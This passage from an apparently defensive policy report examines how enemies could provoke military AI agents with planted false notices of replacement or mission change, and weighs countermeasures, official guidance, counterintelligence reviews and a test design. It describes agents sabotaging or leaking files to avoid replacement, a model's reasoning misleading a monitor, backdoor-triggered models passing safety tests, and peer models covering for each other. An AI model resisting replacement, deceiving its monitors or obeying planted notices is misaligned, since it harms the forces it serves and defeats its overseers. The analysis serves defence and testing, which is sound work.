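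This works less well for an agent like those planned for ECHOTRIBBLE. The agent would carry its tools onto a disconnected enemy network, so headquarters couldn't withdraw them. Its authority would also expire by a clock that the enemy controls, so a defender could end it early by setting the clock forward. The Army would probably have to keep such missions short and narrow. For a base's defences, where stopping is dangerous, the safer fallback is a human crew that can take over, which means continuing to train one.

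### Other measures and what they cost

Each of the other measures mainly affects one of the four conditions for a provocation: reach, belief, harm and benefit. Halving the probability of any two of these conditions cuts the attacker's chance of success to a quarter of what it was.

| Measure | Condition it mainly affects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep news of the agent's future out of its context | Reach | The agent can't prepare its own handover |
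| Avoid prompts that put the mission above all else | Harm | The agent may give up too easily |
| Train the agent in reasons for good conduct | Harm | The agent may judge its orders too |
| Pause and report when orders conflict | Harm | An enemy can cause pauses |
| Give the agent narrow authority | Benefit | The agent is less useful |
| Require human approval for irreversible acts | Benefit | Work slows down and reviewers tire |
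| Use models from more than one developer | Harm, across many agents | More testing, and perhaps a weaker model |

A filter could remove any passage about an agent's own retirement and send it to a member of staff. It wouldn't have to judge whether the passage was true, which filters can't do reliably. Evidence from Gemini models suggests that this could help a great deal, since removing one sentence about wiping the model's weights nearly eliminated sabotage in a test. But an army can't filter out changes of mission in the same way, because a planning agent has to read about them to do its job.

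An army could handle that kind of news by separating reading from acting. ASD recommends dividing duties between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". One agent might read suppliers' emails and fill in a form with fields for item, quantity and delivery date. A second agent would place orders from the form and never see the emails. The form would have no field for a rumour about the programme's closure, but it would also leave out a supplier's useful warning about a strike at the factory unless someone had added a field for it.

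A system prompt can set strict limits on an agent's actions without insisting that it complete its mission. *Play*, a guide from the US Department of War (DoW) for its software teams, recommends telling an agent what it "must not" do instead of what it should "try to avoid". An officer could write a prompt that strictly forbids sending files outside the army but allows the agent to report that it can't finish its task. No list of prohibitions will cover every harmful act, however, and an agent that abandons a task at the first obstacle is of little use in a war. An enemy who could change the files that define an agent's behaviour could also rewrite them instead of staging a notice. DoW treats these files as possible routes of attack and recommends restricting who can change them.

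Training in reasons is the only measure here shown to make an agent behave well once it believes it is being replaced or its mission has changed, at least in Anthropic's tests on Claude. Armed forces depend on developers for this training. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, the Department of Defense signed agreements in May with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks, but not with Anthropic, with which it is in dispute. Anthropic has the most detailed public evidence for this training. An agent that has learned to weigh reasons might also refuse a lawful order that looks wrong to it.

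CNAS warns that if the government penalises models whose written reasoning shows signs of misalignment, developers may train them to leave out those signs without correcting the behaviour. A model that openly considers sabotage in a test and rejects it may therefore be a safer purchase than one that never mentions it.

Unlike the other measures, pausing to report a conflict can reveal the attack. If an agent tells its operator that a supplier's email contradicts its orders, staff can check the email and may discover that an enemy has broken into the supplier's network. The enemy can still waste the army's time by forging one conflict after another, but pausing only the affected action, rather than the whole agent, would limit the damage.

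Narrow authority limits the harm a disloyal agent can do, though it doesn't make the agent more loyal. An agent that can't send email to outside addresses can't email a file to the enemy, whatever it has read. ASD also recommends issuing credentials for sensitive actions only when an agent needs them and forbidding agents to change their own permissions.

Human approval works only if the reviewer has time to think. An officer who has to approve 400 actions in an eight-hour shift has at most 72 seconds for each. DoW warns that when reviewers can't keep up with the volume, their approval becomes "compliance theater". A provoked agent may also describe its action misleadingly, much as Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. The officer should therefore see the action and the data behind it before reading the agent's explanation. ASD says that designers or operators, not the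 agent, should decide which actions need approval, and that any request to delete logs should wait for human approval.

Using models from more than one developer changes how the risk is spread. In the earlier example, where an army ran 1,000 agents on a single model, the attacker had a 2% chance of getting about 30 useful acts. If half of the agents ran on a second, independent model with the same risk, the attacker would have about a 4% chance of some success but would usually get only about 15 useful acts, so the average number of useful acts would stay the same. The army would be more likely to suffer an incident, but half of its agents would probably still be working normally during one.

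CNAS recommends buying from at least two independent developers for sensitive uses, partly so that one model can check another. For this to work, the second model has to be nearly as capable as the first. It also has to report the first model's misbehavior, and the peer-preservation experiments make it doubtful that it would. Two developers' models may also have learned from the same stories about rebellious machines, so their reactions may not be independent.

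### What official guidance covers

Much of the official advice on securing agents would help against provocation, although it was written with other threats in mind. ASD's guidance, which explicitly covers defence, describes hidden commands in emails and agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown. It doesn't mention that an enemy could cause such misrepresentation by planting false news.

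To detect goal drift, ASD advises comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved list before it acts. But an agent that leaks a file to save a radar programme may still be pursuing the approved objective of delivering the radar on time, so it would pass. ASD also recommends checking for differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does, which is more likely to catch the leak.

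ASD and its partners also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The US Department of War (DoW) is moving much faster and plans to deploy the first targeting agents from its Agent Network project within the project's first year. Its guide for software teams is more cautious. The guide includes a scale of autonomy from 0, where the AI only makes suggestions, to 5, where it can deploy its own code. Teams working with data above the least sensitive level should start at 0 or 1. The scale applies only to writing software, but setting autonomy separately for each task would make sense in military operations too. DoW says it is still building its playbook for developing office agents quickly and securely.

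Other guidance deals with what happens after an agent goes wrong. In October 2026, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). One of the three, the standards institute NIST, also lists single agents and teams of agents among the proposed uses for a set of AI security controls.

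Vincent reports that a US Senate bill backed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon when their models evade safeguards or act without prompting. Companies would have seven days to report worrying behaviour after finding it material. If a developer discovered that a certain kind of news made its model act against its operator, the Pentagon could learn of it within days. Judging by the requirements Vincent describes, the bill, which is not yet law, would not require anyone to look for such triggers.

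### Counterintelligence officers for AI

Graves proposes a new job in intelligence agencies, for someone with a counterintelligence background who understands the technical work of model auditors. This officer would start the day by reviewing which agents had used which data, which reports they had helped to write, and whether they behaved differently when the stakes were high. The officer would also recheck each agent periodically, as agencies do with cleared staff, to account for new threats and changes in the model's training. If an agent proved unreliable, the officer would trace which judgments it had influenced and which decisions had relied on them.

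Periodic rechecks are better at catching an ordinary spy than a provoked agent. Robert Hanssen, one of Graves's examples, worked in FBI counterintelligence while spying for Moscow for more than two decades, so a good enough check could have exposed him at many points in his career. A provoked agent is loyal until it reads the notice that it will be replaced or its mission changed. A check the day before would find nothing wrong unless it included a staged notice to test how the agent responds.

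A threat of replacement works much like coercion, and a changed mission works much like an appeal to ideology. Counterintelligence officers know how enemies use both to recruit people. Graves writes that AI models don't betray their users for money, ideology, coercion or ego, which may be true of their motives, but doesn't discuss notices planted to provoke them. The reviews Graves describes concentrate on what an agent can reach and what it does. An officer looking for provocation would also have to ask who wrote the material the agent read.

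As Graves notes, investigators can pause, copy and question an AI agent. After a leak, they could therefore run a test that is impossible with a human suspect. They could restore a copy of the agent to the moment before the leak and run it several hundred times with the suspicious notice in its context, then several hundred times without it. If the copies leaked often with the notice and almost never without it, the notice very probably caused the leak. The test requires complete logs and a stored copy of the exact model, which an army that changes models often could easily fail to keep.

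Officers might also inspect the model's internal activity. Graves describes an Anthropic tool that translates this activity into ordinary language, though only partially. The tool showed Claude Mythos Preview considering how to avoid detection while cheating on a training task. A similar tool might reveal, before an agent acted, that it had started to treat its own headquarters as a threat.

### Evaluations in realistic military settings

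CNAS recommends realistic simulations of national security systems. These would resemble the ranges where armed forces practise cyber operations. They would make it harder for a model to recognise a test, and could show whether military work makes models more likely to misbehave.

A realistic test environment would not by itself reveal whether an agent can be provoked. CNAS describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models to misbehave only in response to a certain trigger. The models passed standard safety tests because the tests didn't contain the trigger. An agent could likewise complete a month of simulated planning without fault and still react badly to news that the simulation didn't include.

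Another CNAS recommendation deals with this uncertainty by assuming that the agent is disloyal. A red team (people who play the attacker) would get the same access as the agent, such as its email account or code repositories, and look for ways to do harm without being detected. This would test an army's defences against a disloyal agent whatever the cause, including provocation. The exercise can't show how likely an agent is to become disloyal, and human players may choose different acts from a model. But the army would have less need to predict what provokes its agents if it could contain the worst they might do.

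According to CNAS, the US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Department of Defense to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and requires the intelligence community to set standards for testing them before purchase. Both the framework and the standards could include tests that use staged notices of replacement or mission change. But testing before purchase would not be enough, because an agent's reaction may depend on the system prompt and tools it receives later.

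### A test that would measure the risk

An army could measure how easily its agents can be provoked with a fairly simple experiment. It would give copies of one agent the same task and authority, and change only the news they receive and the setting.

In a third of the runs, the agent would read no notice of replacement. In another third, its simulated headquarters would decide to replace it and tell it so through a verified channel. In the rest, the agent would read the same news through a channel that an outsider could use, and any proper check would show the news to be false. Half of the runs in each group would be set in an army and half in a company. For example, the agent might schedule fuel deliveries to forward bases in one setting and to petrol stations in the other. In both, it would have equivalent tools and superiors who answer messages.

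The researchers would count separately how often the agent carried on, reported the notice, stopped, resisted or did harm, and how often the harm would have helped an enemy. The main result would be the harm that the false notice adds:

added harm = P(harm, given a false notice) − P(harm, given no notice)

Subtracting the civilian figure from the military one would then show whether a military setting makes agents easier to provoke. The runs with a real notice would measure the opposite risk, that an agent which never reacts to false news may also refuse to stop when its commanders need it to.

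Detecting rare reactions takes many runs. If an agent did no harm in 3,000 independent runs, researchers could be 95% confident that its rate of harm was below about 0.1%. Doing 3,000 runs for each combination of three kinds of notice and two settings would take 18,000 runs. Testing replacement and a changed mission separately would raise the total to 30,000, well below the number in Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown study. The runs should cover many different tasks and notices, because repeating one scenario 3,000 times would provide little evidence about others.

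An average rate could still understate the risk, because an enemy would look for the notice that works best. A red team should do the same and report its most successful result alongside the average. Researchers should also repeat some runs while suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, in case the agent behaved well only because it suspected a test. They would have to repeat the experiment whenever the army changed or retrained the model.

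The results would be sensitive because enemies could also use a list of notices that provoke the army's agents. The army could publish the method and the overall rates but share the successful notices only with the developer, which would need them to fix the fault. Allies that use the same model would also have a strong claim to see the notices.
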